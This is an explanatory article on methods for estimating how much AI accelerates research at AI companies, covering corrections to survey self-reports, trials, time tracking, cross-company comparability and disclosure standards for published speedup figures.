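Adding percentage points limits the corrected speedup to about 2.6x, because even someone who reported that AI had reduced their working time to zero would get a corrected time of 39% of the original. This is a good reason to doubt the method for large speedups, but it doesn't establish that the ratio is right. METR considers it plausible that people's errors are multiplicative, meaning that they exaggerate by a factor instead of a fixed amount, but it raises this only as a possible reason for averaging survey answers with a geometric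 mean.

METR's slowdown estimate is also subject to chance, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Across that interval, the ratio method adjusts a reported 4x speedup to between 2.3x and 3.1x, and the percentage-point method adjusts it to between 1.2x and 2.1x. These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the developers' average belief.

The larger problem is that the gap may not apply to Anthropic at all. The people, the tools and the question were all different. In the 2022 web server trial, programmers even underestimated their gain, guessing about 35% when they had taken 56% less time. If they meant 35% less time, the ratio from that trial would turn a reported 4x into

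4 × (0.65 / 0.44) ≈ 5.9x

and the percentage-point method would turn it into 25x. Depending on the trial and the arithmetic, the same 4x can thus become anything from 1.6x to 25x, before allowing for chance.

A company could get a more relevant correction by running a trial with its own staff and asking the participants how much faster AI had made them. If the gap between the reported and measured speedups stayed stable across repeated trials, the company could use cheaper surveys between trials. The correction would still apply only to that company, its survey question and its current tools.

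### Several methods at each company

Every method has weaknesses, so it makes sense to use more than one. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research automation and its effects, and argue that different metrics "can compensate for each other's weaknesses". Besides surveys and experiments, their list includes how researchers spend their time, how a company uses its computing power, and what share of its research budget goes to computing.

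They consider staff surveys highly feasible. Companies would ask about separate kinds of work, such as coding, data analysis and reviewing AI output. For each, staff could estimate how much faster they work with AI, how many hours it saves them per week and how their tasks have changed. Companies could then compare teams, for example to see whether AI helps safety research less than it helps developing new capabilities.

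Survey answers can be incomplete as well as subjective, according to Chan and colleagues. Once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave the gain out of their answers, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Surveys can also miss new work that automation creates, such as reading agents' logs, and this makes AI look more useful than it is.

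METR's trials compare people who use AI with people who don't. Chan and colleagues propose trials with a third group, in which AI works alone. If AI alone does as well as people with AI, people contribute little to those tasks, and the speedup of an assisted researcher no longer describes what the company could do. Chan and colleagues would also fix in advance how people and AI work together, for example whether a person may take over part of a task.

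They rate such trials as moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and someone has to design the collaboration rules. Where researchers already have results for human experts, adding an AI-only group costs little. But test tasks are tidier than real research, and people's skills vary, so results from a 2027 trial might differ from those of a 2026 trial only because different people took part.

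A record of how researchers spend their time could help to interpret both surveys and trials. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. Suppose staff report that AI quadruples their output, and records from before AI show that they spent 40% of their time coding. If AI makes coding four times as fast and changes nothing else, their overall speedup is

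1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 4) ≈ 1.4x

The company would then know that staff either get a lot of help outside coding or answered only about coding. But staff may object to being monitored by such software, and it can't record the time someone spends thinking about a problem on a walk. It also can't show how people divided their time before AI if the company kept no records then.

One metric can make up for another's weaknesses only if both cover the same people over the same period. Time records from Google can't show whether Anthropic's staff were thinking only of coding when they answered a survey. The argument for mixing methods therefore supports using several at each company, not comparing a survey at one company with logs at another.

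The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let U_A and U_B be the true uplifts at companies A and B. Suppose surveys multiply the true uplift by s and log counts multiply it by l. If A publishes a survey and B publishes a log count, the ratio of their figures is

(s × U_A) / (l × U_B) = (s / l) × (U_A / U_B)

If one company publishes a survey figure and another uses a different method, each figure may be off by a different factor. Nobody knows the ratio of those factors, so readers can't reliably infer the ratio of the companies' true speedups from the published figures. If both companies publish surveys that are off by the same factor, that factor cancels out and the ratio is correct, even though both figures may be too high.

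Suppose surveys give a speedup of 4x at company A and 2x at company B, and log counts give 3x at A and 1.5x at B. With either method, A appears to gain twice as much as B. But comparing A's survey with B's logs would give a ratio of 2.7, and comparing A's logs with B's survey would give 1.5.

The biases cancel only if they are equally large at both companies. Staff at one company might be more enthusiastic about AI or count their output differently. Chan and colleagues warn that differences in data collection could make comparisons between companies misleading, especially when the data depend on subjective judgement. If surveys and logs gave very different ratios, we would at least know that one of the biases differs between the companies.

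### Calls for a common method

Several groups have asked for more consistent measurement. METR would like to repeat its survey inside major AI companies, using the same method, to understand why self-reports differ. In the Redwood Research critique, Greenblatt wants an outside organisation to run standard surveys across AI companies, partly because Anthropic doesn't seem very interested in running careful surveys itself.

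OpenAI wants shared measurement standards and a norm of publishing results. It also argues that the law should require AI companies, including OpenAI, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It doesn't propose a particular measure and describes its own methods as preliminary.

Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations design surveys and build time-tracking tools for companies to use. Companies could also pay these organisations to collect the data using a standard procedure, which would make it harder for a company to adjust the method to its own advantage. For sensitive data, governments could set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets and still show a trend, but the public could not use the totals to compare companies.

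Legal requirements also have drawbacks. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had worked in government and valued what companies already told agencies informally. Strict rules could give company lawyers more control over what companies share and lock in measures that soon become outdated. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give detailed data to the government and more general data to the public. As of January 2026, they found that new transparency rules in California and the European Union did little to reveal how far AI companies had automated their research.

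Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which is the clearest sign of convergence. But Anthropic uses the list to rate how far AI automates each task, while OpenAI uses it to sort its agents' tokens by task. A common list makes it easier to see what each company is describing, but a share of tasks can't be compared with a number of tokens. The two companies' staff surveys also ask different questions. It is unclear whether any outside group had run the same questionnaire at several AI companies by December 2026.

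### What a published figure has to state

Companies don't have to wait for a common standard to make their figures easier to interpret. A reader needs to know:

- **Quantity:** whether the figure concerns speed, value, amount of output or use of AI, and whether it applies to a task, a person, a company or the overall pace of progress.
- **Baseline:** whether the comparison is with no AI, an older model or an earlier period, and how the company estimated what would have happened without the AI in question.
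- **People:** who took part, how many others declined, and who counts as a "researcher" or "contributor".
- **Tools and dates:** which models people used, including unreleased ones, and over what period.
- **Tasks:** whether the figure includes work that nobody would have done without AI.
- **Calculation:** the exact question or counting rule, the type of average, and how widely the results vary.
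- **Changes:** what is different from the last published figure, with results from both methods for at least one period.
- **Selection:** which other measures the company collected, and how much it trusts this one.

Greenblatt complained that the Mythos Preview system card left out several of these details about its 4x figure. Anthropic later supplied many of them, including the number of respondents, the no-AI baseline and the restriction to projects respondents would have worked on anyway.

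OpenAI specifies the unit, the month and the group of people for its figure of 3.1, but not how much human work the agents replace or how much supervision they need. To interpret Google's figure of 75%, readers need to know what counts as new code, how the company attributes a line that an engineer has edited, and how much code its engineers produced before and after they had AI.
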